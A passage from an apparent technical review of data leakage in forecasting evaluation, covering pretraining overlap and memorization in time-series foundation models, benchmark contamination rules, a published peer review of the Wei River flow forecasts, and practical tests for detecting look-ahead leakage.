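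It is also unclear how much of the advantage came from training on the outcomes being forecast. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025), another benchmark for pretrained models, distinguishes between training on the earlier, training part of a benchmark series and training on the test part. Aksu and colleagues attribute the gain to leakage from the training sets. If the overlap went no further, the original Moirai had learned how traffic behaves on those particular roads, as any model fitted to the data would, but its forecasts didn't use the future of the test series. The result still wouldn't be zero-shot, and the test would be unfair to models that hadn't been trained on the same data.

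### Rain gauges inside and outside the Chronos corpus

Yang and colleagues measured direct leakage in a released model, without retraining it, using daily rainfall from the archive of NOAA, the US weather agency. The Chronos corpus includes one subset of the archive's gauges, the US Historical Climatology Network, but does not list the neighbouring gauges of the co-operative network. They took 300 windows from each group between 2010 and 2014, each 576 days long to match the length of the model's training sequences.

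A dataset's name in a corpus listing doesn't prove that the corpus contains a particular window, so they compared the windows with the released training files day by day. After they converted hundredths of an inch to tenths of a millimetre, 299 of the 300 windows matched exactly. They dropped the remaining window because the files lacked one of its days.

#### A score that depends on the model

The usual error measures were uninformative on these data because about 73 per cent of days are dry, so every model's median forecast is zero on most days. The 46-million-parameter version of Chronos had a mean absolute scaled error of 0.6398, exactly the same as a forecast of no rain at all.

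Yang and colleagues therefore used token cross-entropy, the loss that Chronos minimises in training. If the model assigned probability p to the token that occurred, the loss for that day is −ln p. They gave the model the true value after each day and added up the losses over the 64 days and a final end marker. A lower total means that the model assigned a higher probability to the whole sequence that followed.

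The loss was higher for gauges in the corpus than for those outside it, although it should be lower if having seen a window helps. For the 46-million-parameter model, the average loss was 139.69 inside the corpus and 134.65 outside.

#### The difficulty adjustment

This doesn't mean that training on a series makes the forecasts worse. The gauges in the corpus are harder to forecast, perhaps because the network selected them for long records and even coverage of the country. A real benefit from having seen them could be hidden behind that difference. Yang and colleagues measured the difficulty of each window without using any model:

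d = mean daily rainfall in the horizon / mean absolute change from day to day in the lookback window

A window with 3 mm of rain a day in its horizon, after a lookback window in which rainfall typically changed by 4 mm from one day to the next, has a d of 0.75. They then fitted the equation

loss = α + β × (1 if the gauge is in the corpus, otherwise 0) + γ × d + error

Here β is the gap that remains between windows of equal difficulty, and leakage would make it negative. The bound in the last column is the lower end of the interval as a percentage of the average loss outside the corpus. For the 46-million-parameter model, the bound is 6.46 / 134.65 = 4.8 per cent.

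| Chronos parameters | β | 95% interval | Largest benefit consistent with the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | +2.59 | −7.11 to 12.46 | 5.2% |
| 46 million | +3.15 | −6.46 to 12.89 | 4.8% |
| 201 million | +2.82 | −6.32 to 12.11 | 4.9% |
| 709 million | +2.57 | −6.33 to 11.69 | 5.0% |

The estimates are still in the opposite direction from what leakage would produce, and every interval includes zero. A benefit of 4.8 per cent would mean that the model put, on average, about 10 per cent more probability on each observed value.

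The bound assumes that the loss rises linearly with d and that nothing else separates the two groups. Three other definitions of difficulty gave tighter bounds, between 0.8 and 3.3 per cent, with the highest coming from the share of dry days in the horizon. Nearby gauges record the same storms, and treating them as a single unit raised the main bound to between 5.2 and 5.7 per cent.

Yang and colleagues also ran a check that doesn't use the difficulty measure. They scored five versions of three other models (Moirai, Lag-Llama and Google's TimesFM) whose published corpora don't list these gauges. Like Chronos, all five had higher losses on the gauges in the Chronos corpus, and by about the same amount. Comparing Chronos with them gives a bound of 5.8 per cent. This check assumes that all the models are affected in the same way by whatever makes a gauge hard to forecast.

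The study was not very sensitive. A test of this size would detect a true benefit four times out of five only if the benefit were at least 11.5 per cent. The bound is tighter than that only because the observed gap was in the opposite direction to the one leakage would produce.

#### What the bound leaves out

The comparison isolates what Chronos gained from a gauge's own record. Half of the gauges outside the corpus are within 39 km of one inside it, so Chronos had trained on other gauges' records of many of the same storms. It had also trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather. Any gain from these data, or from learning general patterns in American rainfall, should be about the same for both groups and cancel out, so the 5 per cent does not put a limit on indirect leakage.

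The result also applies to only one family of models and one variable, rainfall. Rainfall is irregular, and a model may retain the daily cycle of a particular road or power grid more easily. The gauges counted as outside the corpus were identified from its listing, so if a copy was overlooked, the two groups are more alike than they seem.

### Why newer data make a poor control

Data recorded after a model's release can't have been in its corpus, but they may also be easier or harder to forecast than the data they are compared with. Yang and colleagues collected 1,055 post-release windows from the co-operative gauges, starting in June 2024. The 46-million-parameter Chronos had an average loss of 124.43 on them, about 10 lower than on the 2010 to 2014 windows from the same pool of gauges. Neither set was in the corpus, so leakage can't explain the difference. The newer rainfall was easier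 to forecast, and a statistic computed from the raw data, without any model, could partly tell the two periods apart.

Comparing the windows in the corpus with the new ones would have shown a loss 12 per cent higher on Chronos's training data. That difference would have hidden a real benefit of 5 per cent. If the recent period had instead been harder to forecast, the same comparison would have suggested leakage where there was none.

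### Planted copies

Yang and colleagues tested how many times a model must be trained on a window before it memorizes it. They continued training six released models on their own training set, which contained 8,000 ordinary windows and 180 planted rainfall windows. Each planted window appeared between 1 and 32 times in the set. Training made ten passes over the data, so the models trained on each planted window between 10 and 320 times.

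Some windows were planted in the training data as exact copies. Others were planted only as near-duplicates, with a correlation of 0.99, or as blends with another window, so the model never saw the original. Because training on rainfall improves all rainfall forecasts, a window counted as remembered only if the model improved more on it than on 400 windows that were never planted. Each combination of form and dose had ten windows, and it passed if at least four of them showed a larger improvement than 95 per cent of the unplanted windows, or if their average improvement was significantly larger than that of the unplanted windows.

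| Model | Exact copies | Near-duplicates | Blends |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM 1.0, 200 million parameters | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| TimesFM 2.0, 500 million parameters | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| Chronos, 709 million | 20 | None | None |
| Chronos, 46 million | 20 | None | None |
| Lag-Llama | 80 | None | 10, but not at higher doses |
| Moirai, small | None | None | None |

The numbers are the fewest exposures at which the planted windows became detectable. In a second run, which scored the windows after every pass, exact copies became detectable after 8 exposures in the larger Chronos and after 9 in the smaller TimesFM. The thresholds for exact copies therefore range from 8 to 80 exposures, except in Moirai, where they were not detected even at 320.

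These doses are far higher than those in Chronos's pretraining. Yang and colleagues estimate from its sampling procedure that each day of a rain-gauge record appeared, unblended, in about 1.2 training sequences. Because the sequences start at random points, a given 576-day window would have appeared in exactly that form only about once in 551 cases. This explains why the benefit on the real gauges was too small to detect. The planted copies also made up 19 per cent of the experimental training set and came last in training, which should make them easier to memorize than anything in a real corpus.

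TimesFM is a worrying exception. It memorized series that it had seen only as near-duplicates or blends, and its developers trained it on several passes through the corpus. For such a model, removing the test series from the corpus may not be enough to prevent leakage.

The result for Moirai may be compatible with the large gains in the retraining experiment, although the two seem to conflict. The planted test used the small Moirai because the large one could not be trained stably, and the small one had gained only 0.04 on average from leaked data. The original Moirai had also trained on whole traffic datasets, so it could have learned the traffic patterns of those roads from thousands of windows without memorizing any single window.

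### Four responses

#### Declaring the overlap

Aksu and colleagues supply a pretraining corpus of about 230 billion values that has no overlap with the GIFT-Eval test data. Developers may use other data, but the benchmark then relies on them to disclose it so that readers can see which results are affected. A model that avoids overlap with one benchmark's test data may still overlap with another's. Salesforce retrained Moirai 2.0 on the GIFT-Eval corpus plus additional data, according to the website of TS-Arena, a live forecasting benchmark. The same model has a declared overlap with 28 per cent of the tasks in fev-bench.

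#### Replacing the affected scores

Shchur and colleagues also rely on disclosure, but they replace a model's score on any task it has trained on with the score of Chronos-Bolt, which was the strongest model without any overlap when the benchmark appeared. This lets them score every model on the same set of tasks without shrinking the benchmark as new models are submitted.

The rule removes most of the incentive to train on the test data. It also moves a model's results closer to those of Chronos-Bolt, which worsens the results of a stronger model and could improve those of a weaker one. In practice it made little difference. When Shchur and colleagues left out Moirai 2.0 and the ten tasks that any other model had trained on, the ranking of the remaining models stayed the same.

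Undeclared overlap could still affect the ranking, because some of the leading models have very similar errors. TiRex and TimesFM 2.5, in second and third place, have errors of 57.4 and 57.8 per cent of a simple seasonal baseline's. The rain-gauge study could not rule out a 5 per cent benefit from overlap, and a much smaller one would reverse their order if it carried over to this measure.

The rule also does not cover indirect leakage. If a model has trained on the hourly version of a series, the daily version is still treated as unseen. Meyer and colleagues argue that the two versions should count as dependent, since they record the same events and a good model should recognise the pattern at either frequency.

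#### Detecting what a model has seen

Researchers would not have to rely on disclosure if they could tell from a model's behaviour whether it had trained on a series. Yang and colleagues tested four detection scores based on the model's loss. When windows had been planted in the training data 320 times, all four scores distinguished exact copies from unplanted windows almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 0.99. On the real rain-gauge data, the AUC was between 0.48 and 0.50, no better than guessing.

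They also tried one signal from TSFMAudit, a method that briefly trains a model on a dataset and measures how it adapts. A model's weights should need to change less for data it was already trained on, but Chronos's weights changed slightly more for the gauges in its corpus than for the others. They did not test the full method, which combines several signals over whole datasets.

Leakage may still inflate a score when a detector finds none, since the model might benefit in a way that the detector misses. Yang and colleagues therefore put an upper limit on the benefit instead. Shchur and colleagues consider automatic detection an open research problem and disclosure the only practical option for a public benchmark.

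#### Forecasting before the outcome exists

Meyer and colleagues want benchmark designers, rather than model developers, to be responsible for preventing leakage. Developers could train on any data, but every test value would have to come after the last training value of every model in the comparison. This would also rule out indirect leakage, because no training corpus could contain a correlated series that covers the test period.

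*TS-Arena* (2025) describes a platform that goes further by collecting forecasts before the outcomes are known. For one set of German electricity-demand series, with a value every 15 minutes, a round opens at 8:00 UTC. The platform sends out the latest 1,000 values, and participants have until 8:14 to submit forecasts for the next day. It rejects late forecasts and scores the rest once the day is over. It also stores every version of the data so that researchers can reconstruct what was known at each forecast origin, which guards against the leak from data revisions. *LiveHouse-TS* (2026) proposes another live benchmark, using data from after the models' training cutoffs.

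In a live test, all the models forecast the same values, so an easy week helps all of them. This avoids the problem with newer data in the rain-gauge study, which compared one model's scores on two periods of different difficulty. But a live test can't measure how much leakage had inflated a model's older scores. Shchur and colleagues add that waiting for outcomes is too slow for people who are still developing a model, and they regard live tests as a complement to fixed benchmarks.

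### Language models and past forecasting questions

Researchers also test language models on forecasting questions whose answers are already known, such as whether a country would launch a missile before a certain date. The model may search the web, with a filter meant to exclude pages from after the question opened. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) checked Google's filter on 393 questions and found that for 41 per cent, at least one page revealed the answer. One database of missile launches dated from 2017, but its owners had kept adding launches until 2023. The paper then tested a language model, gpt-oss-120b, on 93 questions from 2025 and measured the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25.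 The model scored 0.244 without any pages, 0.242 with pages free of later information, and 0.108 with pages that leaked strongly. All 93 questions had at least one page that revealed the answer, so the average effect over all questions would be smaller. Leakage can also come from the training data, and comparing scores before and after the training cutoff is as unreliable here as it was for rainfall. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) scored five leading models only on questions resolved after their cutoffs, and four of them still did better on the older questions, which an auditor would normally take as a sign of leakage.

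## How referees and replicators test a suspicious result

Many journals keep their referees' reports confidential, but *Hydrology and Earth System Sciences* publishes them with the authors' replies. In its published reviews, John Quilty, whose thesis had criticised the misuse of wavelets, questioned the Wei River forecasts of Zuo and colleagues. His checks came close to a general test for leakage, which is to change the data after the forecast origin and see whether the forecast changes.

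### The review of the Wei River forecasts

A preprint published on 20 December 2019 reported that support vector regression predicted monthly flow much better with components from variational mode decomposition than with past flows alone. Quilty (2019) responded the next day in a signed report, *Interactive comment on “Two-stage Variational Mode Decomposition and Support Vector Regression”*, advising against publishing the paper in its current form.

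Quilty doubted the size of that gap. The test covered the last 120 months, from 2009 to 2018. To prepare the model for boundary effects, Zuo and colleagues had mixed the samples from 1999 to 2008 with the earlier training samples and shuffled them. Quilty found it very difficult to see how this step could produce such accurate test forecasts, because the components looked so different before and after 1999.

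Quilty attached scripts that showed two weaknesses of variational mode decomposition. A series' components should stay the same over the shared dates when the series starts and ends one step later, or when one new data point is added, but in both cases they changed, mostly at the ends. He also asked for pseudo-code of the splitting, decomposition and shuffling, and ideally the code and data, so that others could verify the gap.

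The preprint's only model without decomposition was plain support vector regression. In his last major request, Quilty asked for comparisons with two more baselines: ARIMA, a classical linear model that forecasts from past values and past errors, and his own one-sided wavelets, for which he supplied code.

In their April 2020 *Reply to John Quilty*, Zuo and colleagues accepted most of these points. They repeated both of Quilty's checks on the Huaxian flows and got the same result, published their code and data, and added the ARIMA and wavelet comparisons. They also withdrew a statement that boundary effects reached only a few training values, but maintained that most of the errors were negligible. They declined his suggestion to keep updating the model as new flows arrived.

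The second referee, in an *Interactive comment* (2020), also asked for ARIMA and neural networks and admitted not understanding the shuffling step. Quilty sent a second report on 14 October 2020, and the editor accepted the paper that day, subject to technical corrections.

#### The published scores

The new baseline mattered because ARIMA beat the plain support vector regression and both neural networks. The table shows how far each decomposition model's mean Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (hydrologists' R²) was above or below ARIMA's for forecasts one month ahead, as Zuo and colleagues reported it.

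| Source of the components | 1 month | 3 months | 5 months | 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational mode decomposition | +139% | +135% | +134% | +132% |
| Singular spectrum analysis | +136% | +103% | +101% | +104% |
| Standard wavelet transform | +134% | +2% | −71% | −93% |
| Quilty's one-sided wavelets | −51% | −90% | −79% | −84% |

The first model's mean efficiency was above 0.8 at every horizon. Since an efficiency can't exceed 1, these percentages imply that ARIMA's efficiency was between about 0.34 and 0.42. At the one-month horizon, the decomposition therefore removed more than 70 per cent of the variance that ARIMA left unexplained.

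The score also fell by only 3 per cent between forecasts one month ahead and forecasts seven months ahead. A strong yearly cycle can keep the error nearly constant across horizons. But the plain support vector regression and the neural networks received the last 12 months of flow, so they could have used the same cycle, and they still did worse than ARIMA.

#### What remains debatable

Shuffling the samples from 1999 to 2008 into the training set doesn't by itself leak anything into the test, because those months all come before 2009. But Zuo and colleagues chose the model's settings by ten-fold cross-validation on the shuffled samples. Neighbouring samples share many inputs, so the cross-validation score is probably too good. Those ten years also no longer provide an independent check before the final test. And since only 120 of roughly 670 samples come from the distorted end of a record,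 the chosen settings may mainly suit the undistorted samples.

Their own experiment supports Quilty's doubt that shuffling could explain the high scores. They prepared the test inputs in two ways, each with and without shuffling. In one version, each component value came from a record ending in that value's month. For a forecast of January 2009 made one month ahead, for example, the December 2008 value came from a record ending in December and the November value from a record ending in November. With these inputs, shuffling made the test scores worse. In the other version, all the inputs came from what Zuo and colleagues call an appended decomposition. These inputs raised the scores considerably for most decomposition methods, and shuffling then raised them further.

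The appended decomposition may include the flow being forecast. A diagram by Zuo (2020), in *Comments for hess-2019-565*, pairs the component values at position N − L with the flow at position N, where N is the length of the record and L is the horizon. For the January 2009 forecast, the inputs would then be the December components of a record that already includes January, and that decomposition could not have been run in December.

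If the code works as the diagram shows, every test input depends on the flow the model is supposed to predict. This would be target leakage, and it could explain why the score barely falls as the horizon lengthens, since the record would also contain every month between the origin and the target. It could also explain the shuffling result, because the model could learn from the 1999 to 2008 samples how the end of a record reveals its last flow. Neither referee raised this possibility in the open discussion. Quilty had understood the preprint to keep each month's component values fixed once calculated, which would have avoided the leakage.

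Zuo and colleagues give a different reason for the improvement in their *Reply to Anonymous Referee#2(R2)*. They argue that inputs from a single decomposition keep a relationship with the flow that is lost when values are pieced together from many decompositions. To separate the two explanations, a replicator could decompose the record only up to December 2008 and take all the inputs from that decomposition. These inputs would be equally consistent with one another but would not include the January flow. A replicator could also replace the January flow with an arbitrary number and see whether the forecast changes. The code and data are public, so anyone can run both tests.

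### Changing the data after the forecast origin

Rerunning the original code unchanged would not settle whether a suspicious result is valid. *Model validation in machine learning* points out that an invalid validation can give very similar scores each time it is repeated. *bioLeak* (2026), which introduces a software package for detecting leakage, adds that some leaks persist even when the data split appears well designed, so researchers should also test the finished model.

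A replicator can test for leakage most directly by changing all the data after the forecast origin and running the whole pipeline again. Without leakage, the forecast must stay the same. *Look-Ahead-Freedom as Temporal Non-Interference* (2026) connects this requirement with non-interference in computer security, the property that changing a program's secret inputs never changes its public outputs.

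Here is the test on a series of six values, with the origin at the fourth. The forecast is the smoothed value at the origin.

```
forecast(series, origin):
    smoothed = three-value average along the whole series
    return the smoothed value at the origin

original = 3, 5, 4, 6, 8, 7
future   = 3, 5, 4, 6, 20, 1     (later values changed)
control  = 3, 5, 10, 6, 8, 7     (one earlier value changed)

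a = forecast(original, 4)
b = forecast(future, 4)
c = forecast(control, 4)

if a and b differ:          leak
otherwise, if a equals c:   inconclusive
otherwise:                  no leak found
```

The result depends on whether the average is centred or covers the latest three values.

| Series | Forecast with centred average | Forecast with trailing average |
|---|---|---|
| Original | (4 + 6 + 8) / 3 = 6 | (5 + 4 + 6) / 3 = 5 |
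| Future changed | (4 + 6 + 20) / 3 = 10 | (5 + 4 + 6) / 3 = 5 |
| Control | (10 + 6 + 8) / 3 = 8 | (5 + 10 + 6) / 3 = 7 |

The centred average fails the test. Its original forecast was 6 and the actual next value was 8, so the score alone would not have looked suspicious. The test can therefore find a leak even when the forecasts are poor.

#### Running the test on real code

Gonzalez Lopez de Murillas (2026), in *Spotting Leakage Before It Wrecks Your Backtest*, implements this test for energy demand forecasts. His code changes the data immediately after loading, so the test covers every later step, including model fitting. He fixes the random seeds and allows a small tolerance for rounding. Like the control above, he also repeats the run after changing data the model is allowed to use. If the forecast still doesn't move, the changes never reached the model and the test is uninformative.

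How the later values are changed also matters. Multiplying them all by the same factor keeps them in the same order, and the forecasts of a model that normalises its data may not change. Gonzalez Lopez de Murillas therefore draws a separate random factor for each row. Multiplication still leaves zeros unchanged, which would be a problem for rainfall or hospital counts. The detector in *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026), designed for trading signals, adds random amounts as well as multiplying. A replicator should leave unchanged anything a forecaster could legitimately know in advance, such as the calendar.

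His example contains a deliberate bug. The code should use only weather forecasts published before the demand forecast starts, but it also accepts those published at exactly that moment. The test finds the leak, and he fixes it by changing "≤" to "<".

*Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* adds a second check that deletes the later rows instead of changing them. This can reveal code that depends on the file's length as well as its values. In NumPy, a widely used Python library, a negative position counts back from the end. Code that looks 200 rows back from row 50 therefore reads a row near the end of the file without raising an error. Deleting later rows changes which row it reads.

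A changed forecast proves that information leaked, but the size of the change doesn't measure how much the leak improved the score. A neural network trained on data scaled with a full-series mean may fail the test even though the leak barely improved its accuracy. With ordinary least squares, the same scaling doesn't change the forecasts, so the model passes even if the reported MSE is too low.

#### Why some leaks pass

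If a model's pretraining corpus contained the outcomes, changing them in the test file doesn't remove their influence on the model's weights, so the runs before and after the change benefit equally from the leak. *Look-Ahead-Freedom as Temporal Non-Interference* notes that inspecting the pipeline's code can't rule out this leak either. To test for it, a replicator would have to change the pretraining corpus and train the model again.

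A test that selects values by date misses data revisions for a different reason. A corrected hospital count describes a week before the forecast origin, so the test doesn't change it, even if the correction was made after the origin. Gonzalez Lopez de Murillas avoids this by giving every value two timestamps, one for when it occurred and one for when it became known, and changing the values that became known after the origin.

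The test works only if the time recorded for when each reading became available is correct. In one example, the demand data have no record of that time, so the code assumes that each reading was available immediately. The data pass the test, but they would also pass if the supplier had corrected them months later.

### Forecasting pure noise

A replicator can replace the real data with an artificial series whose best forecast is known. The best forecast is the mean for white noise, which is a sequence of independent random values, and the last value for a random walk. A pipeline that consistently beats these forecasts must be using information from after the forecast date.

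Chance can make a single run misleading. For normally distributed white noise with variance 1, the best forecast has an expected MSE of 1, but over 1,000 test points the measured MSE has a standard deviation of about √(2/1,000), or 0.045. A score of 0.95 could therefore easily occur by chance, whereas 0.70 would be strong evidence of an error in the evaluation. Comparing the model's forecast with the best forecast on the same points removes some of this variation, and using many simulated series removes more.

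White noise is ideal for detecting a window scaled with its own target, because the model's error falls to zero on a series that nobody can predict. It can't reveal a multi-step forecast that receives the true values along the way, because past values of white noise don't help predict even the next one. A random walk reveals this error easily. Over a horizon of 96 steps, the best possible average MSE is 48.5 times the noise variance, but a model that receives the true value after every step can achieve an average MSE equal to the noise variance.

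The artificial data must also share the features of the real data that the suspected step acts on. To test the imputation in the civil war studies, for example, a replicator could replace the outcomes with random ones and keep the same pattern of missing inputs. Without a leak, the AUC should average 0.5. If the artificial data had no gaps, the imputation code would have nothing to fill in, and the test would miss the leak.

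A pipeline can leak and still pass the noise test, because the leak may improve a bad method without making it beat the best forecast, as in the random-walk experiment of Hewamalage and colleagues. The test also can't detect leakage from data revisions or a pretraining corpus, because new noise has no revisions and can't have been in the corpus.

The noise test needs the code but not the original data, which makes it useful when the data are confidential.

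### Comparing the score with the error floor and simple baselines

Referees usually have only the paper, and this comparison is the first thing they can do with it. *Model validation in machine learning* gives the standard breakdown of a model's expected squared error:

expected squared error = noise variance + bias² + variance of the fitted model

Bias is the model's average error over many possible training sets, and the last term measures how much its forecasts vary between those sets. A better model can reduce both terms, but neither can fall below zero, and the noise remains. In the artificial series with a coefficient of 0.8, for example, a better method's one-step MSE can be at most 0.11 lower than that of persistence.

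For real data the lowest achievable error is unknown, so the referee has to judge whether the size of the improvement is plausible. The Wei River model, like ARIMA, received only past flows, and a causal decomposition adds no information to them. The model could still have found a nonlinear pattern that ARIMA missed, but removing more than 70 per cent of the unexplained variance is a large enough improvement that the pattern should be demonstrated. Plotting error against forecast horizon for both the model and a simple baseline makes such a claim easier to judge.

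A weak baseline can hide leakage or make a sound result look suspicious. Before Quilty's review, readers could compare the Wei River model only with a plain support vector regression, which turned out to be worse than ARIMA. A model with additional inputs, such as rainfall, may legitimately beat every model based only on past flows. Some leaks also produce believable scores, as in the Montreal water demand study.

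### Correcting one step and running the model again

A replicator who suspects a particular step can test it by correcting it and keeping everything else the same. The change in the score shows how much the step contributed, which the changed-future test can't measure. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a review of AI trading systems, recommends this approach in general terms and warns that a model that looks strong under a random split can do much worse once researchers enforce chronological order.

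Correcting a leak without changing anything else is hard. When Albelali and Ahmed moved the split before the windowing, for instance, they also changed which days they scored. The corrected FITS comparison also used new training runs and a new search for settings. A replicator should use the same test cases and the same search for the leaky and corrected versions, and repeat each with several random seeds. If the leak affected training, the replicator must also refit the model.

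A lower score after the correction doesn't always prove a leak, because boundary effects in causal components make forecasting harder even apart from the loss of future information. Comparing the two sets of Wei River inputs therefore can't show what caused the gain. The proposed version, which takes all inputs from one decomposition ending at the forecast origin, would be a better control because it removes the future flow and keeps the inputs consistent.

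An unchanged score doesn't rule out a leak either, because two leaks can carry the same information, and removing one makes no difference while the other remains. It is safer to correct every doubtful step first and then restore the original versions one at a time.

### Counting and rescoring the forecasts

If the authors release their forecasts or report how many they made, a replicator can check within minutes whether the forecasts cover the whole test period. If there are too few, the code has skipped part of the test period, as in the benchmarks that drop the last batch.

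A file of individual forecasts is more useful than the overall score. If each row contains the forecast origin, target date, forecast and outcome, a replicator can look for missing or duplicate dates, recalculate the score and compare the outcomes with the public series, all without running the model. The comparison would also reveal whether a researcher had smoothed the outcomes before measuring the error.

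Scoring every month in the test period does not show how the model made the forecasts. The Wei River test period contains 120 months, and the paper describes a test set of 120 values, but the count would be the same whether or not each input contained its target.

### Prospective tests

Collecting forecasts before the outcomes exist protects against every kind of leakage, including kinds that pass the changed-future test. An independent organiser can also prevent scoring errors by scoring all the forecasts.

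The main drawback of a prospective test is the time it takes. Repeating the Wei River test prospectively, with 120 monthly outcomes, would take ten years. Running the published code on flows recorded since 2018 would be quicker but not equivalent. If that code decomposes each record up to and including the target month, the new data would leak in the same way as the old. To prevent this, the replicator would have to cut off the record at each forecast origin before running the code.

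Organisers can also keep existing outcomes secret, as the M4 competition did. Shchur and colleagues point out that organisers must then limit the number of submissions, since entrants could otherwise use repeated scores to tune their models. The organisers also can't show the error on each series, so researchers don't learn where their models fail.

### What each check requires

The table shows which tests would reveal each error. For prospective tests, "yes" means that the error could not inflate the score.

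| Error | Changed future | Noise | Floor and baselines | Corrected step | Count | Prospective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window scaled with its target | Yes | Yes | Often | Yes | No | Yes |
| Full record decomposed | Yes | Often | Sometimes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gaps filled using test outcomes | Yes | If the noise has gaps | Sometimes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Values from the wrong dates | If the true dates are known | Often | Sometimes | Yes | No | Yes |
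| Test windows dropped | No | No | Rarely | Yes | Yes | If the organiser does the scoring |
| Revised data | If publication times are known | No | Rarely | With old versions of the data | No | Yes |
| Pretraining overlap | No | No | Rarely | By retraining | No | Yes |

A referee who has only the paper can check the baselines, the size of the gain and the order of the preprocessing steps. A good diagram may show enough for the referee to ask a specific question, as in the Wei River case. Kapoor and Narayanan's model info sheets would make authors describe the preprocessing steps, but referees would still need the code to confirm that the description is accurate.

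A replicator who has the code and data can run the changed-future test and correct individual steps. If the authors won't release their code, a replicator can still rescore their saved forecasts. Bracher and Funk needed only the forecasts and archived hospital counts to sort the cases by revision size.

Checking a forecast that used data which were later revised requires dated snapshots, which are copies of the data as they stood on each forecast date. Without them, later researchers may be unable to reconstruct what forecasters saw. *The Hidden Look-Ahead* (2026), a study of electricity market data, argues that checking a dataset once isn't enough, because a later change to the pipeline can affect whether the data match what was known at the time. It recommends using timestamps to audit past data and saving new data as they arrive.

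Timestamps can be wrong too. Human experts checked 500 tasks from *LEAF* (2026), a benchmark that gives forecasting models news articles as well as numbers. Automated searches had found the correct publication dates in only 305 tasks, and in 43 the articles revealed something about the outcome. After two AI agents cross-checked the dates, the number of tasks with leaks fell to eight. Five of those eight were electricity tasks in which the date was wrong by one day.
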